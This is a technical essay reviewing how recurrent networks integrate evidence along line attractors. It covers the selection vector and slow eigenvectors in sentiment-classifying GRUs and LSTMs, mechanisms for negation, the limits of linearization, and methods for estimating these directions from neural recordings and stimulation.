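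The sentiment task is also a weaker test of the difference between s and ρ than the motion-and-colour task, where ρ·i was a poor predictor of what the network kept. In the sentiment task, the effective inputs of positive and negative words already pointed in opposite directions and the line ran along the readout, so ρ·i might well have separated the words too. The 2019 results confirm that s determines what evidence the network keeps and that the network stores it along ρ, but they are also compatible with the two vectors being nearly the same.

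### Do the networks mostly count words?

If the linear picture were exact, a network would have no way to use word order. Suppose that every fixed point has the same Jacobians and that the slow mode doesn't decay. With readout vector w, the output after a long enough pause is then

constant + Σ_t (w·ρ)(s·i_t)

Each word adds a fixed amount, β = (w·ρ)(s·i), wherever it appears in the review. This is the formula of a bag-of-words model, a classifier that gives each word one weight and sums the weights of the words in a review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the networks' main activity was "simply counting the number of positive and negative words".

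Comparing the accuracies shows how much anything else could contribute. The last column comes from Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, who reported new results for IMDB a year later.

| Test accuracy, % | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment | IMDB, 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 | 89.47 |
| Vanilla | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 | 89.55 |
| Update gate | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 | 89.43 |
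| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the gated networks beat the bag of words by 1.7 to 2.5 points, and the vanilla network lost to it. On IMDB, the bag of words beat every network in the 2019 study. On the Stanford sentences, the GRU and the LSTM were ahead by half a point or less. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write that the gated networks did a few percentage points better than the bag of words, which is true only of Yelp. A reviewer pointed out that the bag of words was not always worse. But the 2020 LSTM beat the bag of words by 2.1 points on IMDB, so the 2019 LSTM's loss there probably reflects how well it was trained more than any limit of the architecture.

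Two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the use of word order directly. They shuffled the words of each Yelp test review and gave the result to networks trained on normal text. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 points to about 92%, roughly the level of the bag of words. The GRU therefore uses word order, but it can classify most reviews correctly without it. "Mostly counting" is a fair description of these networks on this task, although counting cannot explain the gated networks' advantage on Yelp.

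The vanilla network on Yelp was an exception to the common mechanism, because its state oscillated unstably instead of moving steadily along a line. It also seems to be the best example of a pure word counter in the 2020 study, since shuffling the words hardly changed its accuracy. Both studies report an accuracy of 92.96%, so this is presumably the same network. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that vanilla networks are hard to train, but think the architecture could in principle handle context.

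### The size of the linearization error

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also checked how well the linear approximation predicts the LSTM's next state. At every step, they started from the true state, found the nearest fixed point, and compared the linear prediction with the state the full network reached. The difference was about 10% of the length of the new state.

That error is small relative to the whole state. But the accuracy of s·i depends on the error relative to the change that one word causes. One word usually changes only part of the state, so this relative error would be larger. The study doesn't report it.

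The error also builds up. When the researchers ran the linear rule for many steps without correcting it, its trajectory moved away from the true one, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model that they trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the failure comes from this approximation's small errors, repeated at every word, rather than from linearity itself. The eigenvectors at a fixed point describe what the network does with a word there, but one set of them cannot replace the network for a whole review.

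### How "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line

The 2019 article offered no mechanism for how the networks process "not bad", only speculation that an unknown one existed. The reviewer who had questioned the comparison with the bag of words asked to see at least what the phrase does to the dynamics. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied the question the following year.

The first experiment used an invented language in which the right answer was known at every step. Ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the signs of the next four. A GRU learned to report the running total for random 50-word reviews. It formed a line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along it. "Extremely" pushed the state off the line for one step and "not" for four, exactly as long as each word's effect lasted.

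The researchers used the left eigenvectors of the decaying modes to locate this temporary information. The push from "extremely" had its largest component in a single mode that decays very fast, and the push from "not" in a pair of modes that oscillate. When the researchers removed the fast mode's component from the state just before the word "bad", "extremely" no longer had any effect on it. Removing the oscillating pair eliminated the effect of "not", even when neutral words separated it from "bad". Although decaying modes can't store a total, in this network they held the context for as long as it mattered.

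Nobody tells a network trained on real reviews which words are modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo needed a way to find them. They started the Yelp GRU from a point h* on the line, gave it one word, and called the resulting state h_mod. Then they measured how much the input Jacobian had changed between the two states:

ΔJ_inp = J_inp(h_mod) − J_inp(h*)

If ΔJ_inp is large, the network will respond differently to whatever word comes next. Most of the 10,000 most common words changed the Jacobian very little, but a few changed it a lot. These included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two", "zero" and "poisoning". The numbers make sense because reviewers write "zero stars" and "five stars". The cutoff was arbitrary, though the researchers say it did not matter much.

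After "not" or "extremely", the state of the Yelp GRU took 5 to 10 tokens to return to the line. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance of the states after modifier words. Negating and intensifying words pushed the state to different parts of the plane spanned by these directions. The displacement decayed with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write that modifiers act for tens of tokens, which seems too long, because even with a time constant of 4.3, only a tenth of the displacement is left after 10 tokens.

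To measure what a modifier does to particular words, they took 100 positive and 100 negative words and calculated

w·(ΔJ_inp x)

for each word x. This is the modifier's effect on how far x immediately moves the output. After "the", the values were close to zero. "Extremely" made positive words more positive and negative words more negative. "Not" shifted positive words down and negative words up.

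These measurements identify a possible mechanism, and a further experiment showed that the network depends on it. The researchers removed the state's component in the modifier directions after every word of a review. The network still added up positive and negative words but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely". Its test accuracy fell by about as much as it did with shuffled words. Removing random directions instead had a negligible effect.

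### Whether the effective input or the selection vector changes

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured a change in the effective input, i = J_inp x. The word "bad" has the same input vector x after "not" as elsewhere, but J_inp differs because the network's state differs. In terms Pagan and colleagues later introduced, this is input modulation.

The update gate network shows why the Jacobian depends on the state. Differentiating its update rule with respect to the word gives, for each unit,

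∂h_t/∂x = (h_{t−1} − c) ∂g/∂x + (1 − g) ∂c/∂x

The old state h_{t−1} appears directly in the first term. If "not" raises or lowers a unit's value, a later word that opens or closes that unit's gate will have a different effect on the unit. The old state also affects the new state indirectly, through g and c.

In the GRU, a simple formula captured most of the change:

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ_p ((h_mod − h*)·m_p) A_p

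Each m_p is a direction in the space of hidden states, and each A_p is a fixed matrix that specifies how a displacement in that direction changes the effect of every word. One such term reproduced 83% of the variation in the Jacobian across modifier words, two reproduced 96% and three 98%.

A one-term example shows how this produces a temporary negation. Suppose "bad" normally moves the state by −1 along the line. Suppose also that "not" displaces the state off the line by 1, that this displacement decays with a time constant of 4.3 tokens, and that a displacement of size d adds 1.5d to the movement "bad" causes.

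| Phrase | Displacement when "bad" arrives | Movement caused by "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| bad | 0 | −1 |
| not bad | 1 | +0.5 |
| not the bad | 0.79 | +0.19 |
| not the the bad | 0.63 | −0.06 |
| "bad" ten tokens after the state in "not bad" | 0.10 | −0.85 |

The selection vector does not change in this example. "Not bad" is mildly positive rather than the exact opposite of "bad" because the modifier adds an amount to the word's effect instead of multiplying it by −1. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo note that earlier work on language had found that negation is better described as additive.

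The selection vector could change as well. The study used left eigenvectors only at fixed points on the line and did not recompute them after a modifier. Strictly, a state off the line has no selection vector. The nearest equivalent is how sensitive the state's final position on the line is to a small push at that moment. The recurrent Jacobian also depends on the state, so "not" could change this sensitivity, but the study did not calculate it.

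Using w instead of s is a related limitation, because w captures a word's immediate effect on the output, not its lasting effect. In the invented language, the linear formula matched the full network's immediate response to about 92%, but that check also covers only a single step. The conclusion that the effective input changes is secure, but it has not been measured how much of the lasting effect of "not bad" comes from the effective input and how much from the selection vector.

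### The first and last words of a review

The same GRU gives extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review, for different reasons. It learns its initial state along with its weights, and this state lies far from the line attractor. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that this displacement affects the next words much as the word "extremely" does. Removing the displacement's component in the modifier directions lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews.

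Positive and negative words near the end of a review have extra influence because of relaxation. Such a word changes the output by a large amount at first, and the change then shrinks over about 50 tokens to a smaller, lasting value. When the word comes late, the review ends before the change has finished shrinking. Most of the temporary part of the change came from two decaying modes with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens. Adding 50 blank tokens to each review, which gave all the changes time to settle, lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, or 20 test reviews. This effect and the one described above are real, but they contribute very little to accuracy.

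The shrinking is evidence about the angle between s and ρ, which neither study reports. If the readout w is parallel to ρ, the immediate change in the output is proportional to ρ·i and the lasting change is proportional to s·i, so the two changes would be equal if s and ρ were the same vector. Because the lasting change is consistently smaller, s must differ from ρ, and relaxation must undo part of each word's initial movement, as it did for "amazing" in the example above. This inference depends on how close w is to parallel with ρ, because a readout that deviates from ρ could pick up decaying activity even in a network with s = ρ. The 2019 study found that w and ρ were only approximately aligned, so the shrinking is suggestive evidence for an angle of unknown size.

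### A word-counting model that takes context into account

To test whether they had found the important effects, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added them to the bag-of-words model. Each of 400 modifier words leaves a trace that decays exponentially. While the trace lasts, it switches on additional weights for the words that follow. Two more traces, with their own weights, mark the beginning and end of the review.

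| Model | Yelp, % | IMDB, % |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With beginning and end, own weights | 94.37 | 89.60 |
| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| With modifiers that have their own weights | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With all of these, own weights | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| Best recurrent network | 95.84 (GRU) | 91.59 (LSTM) |

On Yelp, the full version recovered 91% of the GRU's advantage over the bag of words and did better than the LSTM. The article's summary gives only this result, as "greater than 90%". On IMDB, the full version beat the other three networks but recovered only 60% of the LSTM's advantage.

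Modifiers account for most of the gain, and they work considerably better with their own weights than when they only scale the ordinary ones. This fits the finding that "not" changes different words by different amounts. The extended model is easy to interpret, but it has six weights for each of about 90,000 words in the vocabulary, while the bag-of-words model has one. Some of its gain might therefore come from the extra weights rather than from the mechanism. Removing the modifier directions from the GRU provides better evidence that the network itself works this way.

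### Re-analyses and other text tasks

Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, independently analyzed a GRU trained on IMDB. They recorded its hidden states over 64 reviews and fitted a single matrix that predicts each state from the one before, rather than linearizing the network at fixed points. The matrix had four slow components, with eigenvalue magnitudes above 0.99, and they concluded that the attractor has more than one dimension. Two of these components followed positive words and two followed negative words. A faster component responded to phrases such as "not bad".

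The disagreement with the 2019 study is smaller than it looks. An eigenvalue of 0.99 corresponds to a time constant of about 100 tokens, the same as for the second and third modes of the Yelp LSTM. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had acknowledged that such modes probably contribute too. The fitted matrix is also a different object from the recurrent Jacobian M. It is fitted without the input words, so it includes their average effect. Naiman and Azencot had also padded every review to 1,000 tokens.

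The matrix reproduced more than 99% of the network's classifications. Its reported relative error of 0.095 resembles the 10% in the 2019 study, but 0.095 is the average of a squared error, and its square root is about 31%.

Aitken and colleagues found that networks trained to sort reviews into three or five classes use a plane instead of a line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues, a group that shares two members with Aitken's, had expected in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers that a network predicting one to five stars would still use a line. One direction in the plane roughly represents how positive a word is, and the other how intense. "Horrible" therefore has a different effect from several repetitions of "poor", and "okay" counts as evidence for three stars. Because the network has two slow modes, describing what a word adds takes two numbers, one from each left eigenvector. When Aitken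 and colleagues trained networks to sort texts into N unordered topics, the slow points filled a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three topics.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, a more recent extension, studied networks that sorted short spoken requests into seven kinds, such as playing music or asking about the weather. A search from more than 25,000 starting states found three to five separate stable points in each network, along with a number of saddles, rather than the continuous six-dimensional surface of slow points expected from the pattern in topic classification. The requests are only a few words long, so the networks may have little need to hold a precise total. Success at classifying text does not guarantee a line attractor, so each new task needs its own search for fixed points.

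Negation is still difficult for language models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, they named Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Some components inside the models suppress the original answer and promote another from the same category. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, one direction roughly separates the internal states for a phrase from those for its negation. But adding a fixed "not" vector to a phrase does not explain how the model understands negation, much as a fixed contribution from "not" could not explain the GRU.

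These models are transformers, which access all the earlier words instead of compressing them into one hidden state, so s and ρ do not apply to them directly. Both s and ρ apply more easily to state-space models, a newer class of networks that keep a running hidden state. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the eigenvalues of such a model are parameters of its architecture, so we can read its memory from the parameters without first searching for fixed points.

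## Finding the two directions, and where the linear picture fails

Computing ρ and s for a trained network takes a few lines of code. Showing that the two vectors describe what the full nonlinear network does is harder, and finding them in a brain is harder still because nobody knows the brain's update rule.

### A procedure for a trained network

1. Hold the context input at its value for the trial, switch off the evidence, and search for points where q is small, starting from states that the network visits during the task.
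2. At each point, compute the recurrent Jacobian M and the input Jacobian by automatic differentiation. The effective input i is the input Jacobian times the change from the constant context input.
3. Find the eigenvalues and right eigenvectors of M. The eigenvector whose eigenvalue is closest to 1, scaled to length 1, is ρ.
4. Find the right eigenvectors of Mᵀ, which are the left eigenvectors of M. Take the one with the same eigenvalue as ρ, call it ℓ, and set s = ℓ/(ℓ·ρ).
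5. Check the prediction s·i with small pulses in the full network.

Step 4 matches the vectors by eigenvalue because numerical routines may list the modes of M and Mᵀ in different orders. Inverting the matrix V of right eigenvectors avoids this problem, since the rows of V⁻¹ are the left eigenvectors, already in the right order and scale. The sign of ρ can flip between neighbouring fixed points. Where it does, both ρ and s need to be reversed before averaging over the line.

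The pulse check compares two runs of the full network from h*. One receives a pulse and then runs for k steps without evidence, and the other runs without the pulse. Subtracting the second run from the first removes the drift common to both. If Pagan and colleagues' result for the net effect of a pulse applies, the difference should approach λ^k ρ(s·i), where λ is the slow eigenvalue, once k is large enough for the other modes to fade. The late displacement is best measured along ρ, because the displacement along s equals s·i as soon as the pulse arrives and would match the prediction even if the state had not yet relaxed.

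The two tanh units from the comparison of activations and activities show why the size of the pulse matters. The linear approximation predicts that a pulse to the second unit will leave 0.375 of its size in the first unit's activation. Running the full equations for five steps gives these values, each divided by the pulse that caused it:

| Pulse size | Positive pulse | Negative pulse | Average |
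|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.341 | 0.412 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.734 | 0.448 |

At size 0.1, the response to each pulse differs from the prediction by about 10%, but the average of the two differs by less than half a percent. Most of the error in each response cancels in the average because it comes from the curvature of tanh, which shifts the state in the same direction after either pulse. At size 1, even the average is almost 20% too high, and the linear account no longer describes the response well.

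### Forward and backward iteration

Repeated multiplication finds the same two vectors without an eigenvalue routine. If one mode is slower than all the others, M^k approaches λ^k ρsᵀ, and its transpose approaches λ^k sρᵀ. Repeatedly multiplying almost any starting vector by M therefore turns it towards ρ, and repeatedly multiplying it by Mᵀ turns it towards s.

In the network whose M has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), the line-attractor direction is ρ = (1, 0) and the selection vector is s = (1, −1). Repeatedly multiplying (0, 1) by M gives (−0.5, 0.5), (−0.75, 0.25) and (−0.875, 0.125), which approaches −ρ. Repeatedly multiplying (1, 1) by Mᵀ gives (1, 0), (1, −0.5), (1, −0.75) and (1, −0.875), which approaches s.

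A running network performs the forward iteration, and backpropagation performs the backward one. Let g be the gradient of some later output with respect to the next hidden state. A small change δ in the present state changes the next state by Mδ, and so changes the output by

g·(Mδ) = (Mᵀg)·δ

The gradient with respect to the present state is therefore Mᵀg. For a network with readout vector w, going back k steps gives

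(Mᵀ)^k w → λ^k (w·ρ) s

As activity moves forward in time, it lines up with the line-attractor direction ρ, which stores the total. Gradients propagated backward line up with the selection vector, which selects the input. The readout w affects the gradient's length and sign but not its final direction, as long as w·ρ is not zero.

How quickly activity and gradients line up with the slowest mode depends on the gap between the decay rates of the two slowest modes. In the Yelp sentiment LSTM, the second mode takes about 256 tokens to shrink tenfold relative to the first. The average review is shorter than that, so neither activity nor gradients have time to line up fully.

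In a full nonlinear network, backpropagation multiplies by the Jacobians at the states the network actually visits, so it can measure how a small push would affect the final total when the state is far from the line. We need this measurement to tell whether "not" changes the selection of later words as well as their effective input.

### Several slow modes with similar eigenvalues

An eigenvector becomes unreliable if another mode has nearly the same eigenvalue. Suppose M contains a small error δM, and let u_j be the row of V⁻¹ that belongs to the mode v_j. Multiplying the perturbed eigenvector equation by u_jᵀ gives the amount of v_j that the error mixes into ρ:

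(u_jᵀ δM ρ) / (λ_0 − λ_j)

The same calculation for the left eigenvector gives the amount of u_j that the error mixes into s:

(sᵀ δM v_j) / (λ_0 − λ_j)

Both expressions divide by the gap between the eigenvalues. For the LSTM's two slowest modes, the gap is about 0.009, so the division magnifies errors roughly 110 times. The slow eigenvalue is also sensitive to errors, to a degree that depends on the angle between s and ρ.

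In a network of three uncoupled units with eigenvalues 1, 0.99 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 that couples the first two units in both directions turns ρ by 32 degrees. The same error between the first and third turns ρ by only about 1 degree. The plane of the two slow modes is therefore well determined, but the individual directions within it are not. If the two eigenvalues are exactly equal, every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, and the routine returns an arbitrary one. A separately computed ℓ can then be almost perpendicular to ρ, and dividing by ℓ·ρ gives a huge, meaningless s.

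The remedy is to treat the slow modes together. Put their right eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix R and the matching rows of V⁻¹ into a matrix L. While all of these modes persist, an input leaves behind

R L i

Choosing different axes for the plane replaces R by RT and L by T⁻¹L for some invertible matrix T, but the product RL stays the same. Comparisons between fixed points or contexts should therefore use the planes and the products RL instead of individual eigenvectors.

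### Lines that bend and lines that are not there

The two directions can also change along the line. For example, suppose a state in a plane relaxes to a circle of radius 1 by moving straight inwards or outwards. At every point on the circle, s and ρ are both tangent to it and coincide. A small upward pulse of size ε leaves a lasting movement of ε cos θ along the circle, where θ is the angle of the stored state from the horizontal. All of the pulse lasts at 0 degrees, half at 60 degrees, and none at 90 degrees. The same evidence therefore has less effect as the total grows, even though each local approximation is correct. Averaging s over the line would hide this change, so the pulse check needs to be repeated at several points.

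Bending also increases the number of slow modes a linear model needs. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted linear systems to the simulated activity of a network trained on the motion-and-colour task. About a fifth of the fitted modes were slow, because the network integrates along a curve that a single straight mode cannot capture.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. A perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue, so the theorem does not apply. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge this but say it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

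The linear approximation can mislead in principle, as the tanh pair shows. Its slow eigenvalue is exactly 1, but it has no line attractor. With ρ = (3, 2) and z = s·δ, the curvature of tanh changes z by about −0.35z² per step, so a positive displacement slowly returns to the fixed point while a negative one grows. Very close to the fixed point, this drift is so slow that the state seems to stay wherever a pulse leaves it. Running the full network for the length of a trial would show whether the drift matters for the task.

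### One stable fixed point that looks like a line

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* argues that something similar is true of the network that made the selection vector well known. The paper, which Mante co-wrote, analyses a 100-unit network that performs the 2013 task and looks for a spectral submanifold. This is the smoothest curve or surface that is tangent to the slow eigenvectors at a steady state and that the system never leaves once there. Unlike the eigenvectors, it can bend and extend far beyond the region where a linear approximation holds.

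With the sensory inputs off, the dynamics near the network's starting state depend on one stable fixed point with a single slowest mode. Trajectories quickly reach the curve associated with that mode, then move more slowly along it towards the fixed point. On this account, the row of slow points found in 2013 is a set of places on the curve where trajectories move slowly, and the line attractor is not strictly an attractor.

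With a constant sensory input on, the same region contains an unstable fixed point between two stable ones, one for each choice. Changing the relevant input moves the unstable point along the curve, which also moves the boundary between the states that lead to each choice. A fifth-degree polynomial in one variable reproduced the 100-unit network's trajectories with an average error of about 0.03.

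The paper concludes that the input's direction alone does not determine the choice. At a weak input of 0.036, for example, the input's projection onto the curve points towards the wrong choice, but the network still chooses correctly because its state starts on the correct side of the boundary.

This conflicts with the selection-vector account less than it might seem. Near an unstable point, the linear equation for the total is dz/dt = μz + s·c + s·i, where c is the leftover motion and μ is positive. The boundary therefore lies at

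z = −(s·c + s·i)/μ

In this approximation, a steady input moves the boundary by an amount that depends on s·i. If μ = 0.1, s·c = 0 and s·i = 0.02, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.2, and a state that starts at 0 ends on the positive side. The wrong-way projection is also weak evidence against s if the projection is perpendicular to the curve. It then measures ρ·i, which can have the wrong sign even in a perfectly linear integrator.

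Eigenvectors computed with the evidence input off may not describe the network while evidence is arriving, because a steady input can turn a stable resting point into an unstable one. This is less of a problem for short pulses, since the network relaxes after the input is off again.

### Training a network to be more linear

Instead of approximating a finished network, one can train it so that the approximation works. Smith and colleagues train an ordinary network together with a switching linear system, which has its own state a_t. A small additional network looks at the linear system's last state and proposes a point e_t around which to expand. The linear system then follows

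a_t − e_t = M(e_t)(a_{t−1} − e_t) + J_inp(e_t)(x_t − x*)

where x* is the constant context input and both Jacobians come from the ordinary network. Training penalises wrong answers from either system, movement of the ordinary network at e_t, and any distance between the two systems' states. The penalty on movement drives the expansion points towards fixed points, so no separate search is necessary.

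On the selection task, a 128-unit network received two noisy streams for 25 steps and had to output the running sum of whichever stream the context specified. In each context, the linear system accumulated the sum along a single mode with eigenvalue 1, and all other modes decayed quickly. The selection vector overlapped strongly with the relevant input and was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one. Smith and colleagues took their input axes from the input weights, which do not change with context, so this comparison can't show whether context also changed the effective inputs.

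The linear system ran through whole trials and stayed much closer to its network than standard linearization did, even though the standard method started from the true state at every step. Without these resets, the standard method's errors accumulated until it diverged, as happened in the sentiment networks.

A network trained in the ordinary way learned basically the same solution to the selection task, so joint training does not seem to have created the mechanism. In a three-bit memory task, however, joint training did change the mechanism. The ordinary network had stable states separated by saddles, while the jointly trained one had eight points where typically two or three eigenvalues were within 0.025 of 1. The change occurred even when joint training started from the ordinary network's finished weights. Joint training is therefore a good way to obtain an understandable network, but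 using it to find out how an existing network works is risky because it can change the mechanism.

The memory network also gives an unusual example of selection, in which the stored bits take the place of a context cue. At each of the eight points, the leading left eigenvectors overlapped appreciably only with the inputs that would flip one of those bits.

Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory*, limit the nonlinearity itself by using almost-linear networks, in which only P units pass through a rectifier that replaces negative values with zero. The signs of these P units divide the state space into 2^P regions, and the update rule is exactly linear within each region. M, ρ and s are therefore exact until the state crosses a boundary.

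Their context task has only one stream of evidence, unlike the monkeys' task. A cue at the start determines whether the correct answer is the sign of the sum of 100 inputs or the opposite sign. Purely linear networks stayed at 50% accuracy however many units they had. In a linear network the effects of cue and evidence add, so the cue can shift the final state but cannot reverse the effect of the evidence. A network with one linear and one rectified unit reached up to 96%. The cue determines which of two regions the rectified unit mostly occupies, and the linear unit accumulates the evidence with opposite signs in the two regions. The input enters outside the rectifier, so the effective input is the same in both regions and the reversal must come from the recurrent dynamics.

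A second test is closer to selecting one feature and ignoring another. Rodents had to respond to either the side or the pitch of a sound, depending on the rule, while researchers recorded from their auditory cortex. Brenner and Koppe trained networks on 723 correct trials to reproduce both the choices and the spikes. Linear networks levelled off at about 87% correct. The networks that exceeded 99% sent 97% of trials into regions used for only one rule, compared with 32% in unsuccessful networks. But linear networks with three units often solved the task perfectly when they did not have to reproduce the spikes. Each trial also presented the stimulus only once, so the test provides little information about evidence accumulation.

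### Why recordings reveal ρ more readily than s

Suppose small random pushes with covariance Σ reach an integrating network at every step. After T steps, the covariance of its hidden state is

Σ + MΣMᵀ + M²Σ(Mᵀ)² + … ≈ T(sᵀΣs) ρρᵀ

plus terms that stay bounded. The largest term grows with time and points along ρ, so a standard principal component analysis will find ρ if the recording is long enough. The selection vector affects this term only through the single number sᵀΣs, and many different vectors give the same number.

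In a film-review classifier that Brenner and Koppe trained, the first principal component accounted for 98% of the variance in activity and was almost exactly parallel to the slow right eigenvector, with a cosine above 0.999. Principal component analysis does not estimate the left eigenvector.

Measuring s requires pushing the state in a known direction and observing how much of the push lasts. Each push i gives one number, s·i, so a network of N units requires N independent pushes. The rats' tones provided only two kinds of push, and their effective inputs were unknown. Pagan and colleagues say that a full account will require an estimate of s in each context. They suggest recording many neurons simultaneously and fitting the recordings with models such as LFADS, which infers a recurrent network from single trials. Smith and colleagues have put their switching linear system inside LFADS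 and applied it to recordings of 202 neurons in a reaching monkey. One linear system described all 108 kinds of reach. Its eigenvectors are easy to compute, but a good fit does not guarantee that they match those of the brain's dynamics.

### What linear fits and natural fluctuations can identify

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues showed how serious this problem is by fitting two types of model to the monkey recordings. One type kept the recurrent dynamics fixed and let context change the inputs, while the other kept the inputs fixed and let context change the recurrent dynamics. They fitted each type 100 times from random starting values. The best models of each type explained about 27% of the variance in noisy, unsmoothed responses, roughly as much as a considerably more flexible model.

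In both types of model, choice-related activity late in the trial lay along the slowest right eigenvectors, and its main direction was on average 18 degrees from the choice axis of the 2013 study. The two types differed in how they selected the relevant input. In the models with changing inputs, irrelevant motion was about 38% weaker than relevant motion, and irrelevant colour was 22% weaker. The input directions also turned, by about 33 and 25 degrees. In the models with changing dynamics, the left eigenvectors turned instead.

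The slowest left eigenvector alone does not account for selection in either type. Its overlap with the irrelevant input was close to zero, as in the trained network. But the relevant input acted most strongly on modes with time constants of 140 to 224 milliseconds, much shorter than the 750-millisecond trial, so a search for a single selection vector s could miss much of the early integration.

The researchers then fitted both types to a trained network whose inputs, by design, did not depend on context. Again both fitted equally well. The incorrect type needed very many dimensions and extreme amplification, which hinted at the mismatch, but neither type showed these signs when fitted to the monkey data. This is strong evidence that goodness of fit to averaged activity can't determine which type is correct.

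Galgali and co-workers (2023) tried to get more information from the same kind of recording by using the differences between trials. They subtracted the average response for a condition from each single trial and studied how the remainder, called the residual, evolved. Because the subtraction removes the input that all trials share, residuals act like the effects of small natural pushes. In the simplest case they follow

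e_{t+1} = M e_t + new noise

so comparing successive residuals gives an estimate of M, and M gives s. In the prefrontal cortex of macaques that reported decisions with eye movements, the residual dynamics changed over time but were consistently stable. A saddle would make some residuals grow, so this result counts against one in the recorded activity. They attributed the strong rotations during eye movements to inputs from other areas.

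Using natural fluctuations as pushes has two problems. First, they may come from another area with its own memory. A unit that only copies an input with eigenvalue 0.9 produces residuals that also decay by a factor of 0.9 per step, so it appears to have memory when it has none. Second, fluctuations accumulate along ρ, and the data contain much less variation along the quickly decaying directions, which determine s.

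Deliberately pushing the activity would avoid both problems. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated brief pushes along the first 20 principal components of the recorded activity. Several pushes grew before fading in the models with changing dynamics, but they only decayed in the models with changing inputs. Models in which both could change gave intermediate results. The size of the whole response distinguished the models better than movement along the decision axis did, so an experimenter would need to measure activity in many directions. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* also argues that activity outside the decision axis is important, using recurrent networks fitted to large-scale recordings.

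### Models that use stimulation

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, work out what stimulation can identify when the underlying variables are hidden. In their model, each hidden variable normally depends on the previous state. A stimulus that targets a variable sets its next value, apart from noise, regardless of the previous state. They prove that suitable interventions determine the hidden variables up to their order, scale and zero point. For every pair of variables, some intervention must target exactly one of the two.

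Rescaling the variables separately still changes the angle between s and ρ, so even an ideal experiment of this kind would determine the eigenvalues and the relative lasting effects of different inputs, but not that angle. The stimulus also replaces a variable's value, whereas the pulses used to define s·i add to it. If the variable would have been 0.3 and the stimulus sets it to 1, the effective push is 0.7, so the lasting effect depends on the state at that moment.

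Tolle and colleagues tested whether the method can distinguish a point attractor, a line attractor and a system with two stable states. They note that Galgali and co-workers had shown that these systems can produce indistinguishable trajectories. They used simulated data with two hidden variables, ten observed signals, and stimulation of both variables. A linear version of the model recovered the point and line attractors but merged the two stable states into one. The nonlinear version recovered all three systems.

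In further simulations of the two-state system, accuracy rose from near chance without stimulation to near its maximum with about 600 interventions. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing. Reconstruction accuracy for the observed signals was a poor measure of success, because it stayed high even when the model had failed to recover the hidden dynamics. Accuracy in predicting a whole trajectory from its starting state was a much better measure.

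The tests on real stimulation instead measured how well the models predicted neural responses. The macaque data came from the prefrontal cortex of one animal, with 96 electrodes, 12 stimulation sites and 685 stimulated trials. The nonlinear model predicted held-out responses better than the linear one, and its advantage in predicting whole trajectories was largest under stimulation. The human data came from one epilepsy patient with electrodes inside the brain. At a stimulation site left out of training, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. That comparison used ten trials, and the site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training.

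Real electrical stimulation may also fail to override a variable's past as completely as the theorem assumes, though simulations suggest that the method still works when the override is somewhat incomplete. Tolle and colleagues did not use either set of recordings to decide between a line attractor and its alternatives, or to estimate a selection vector.
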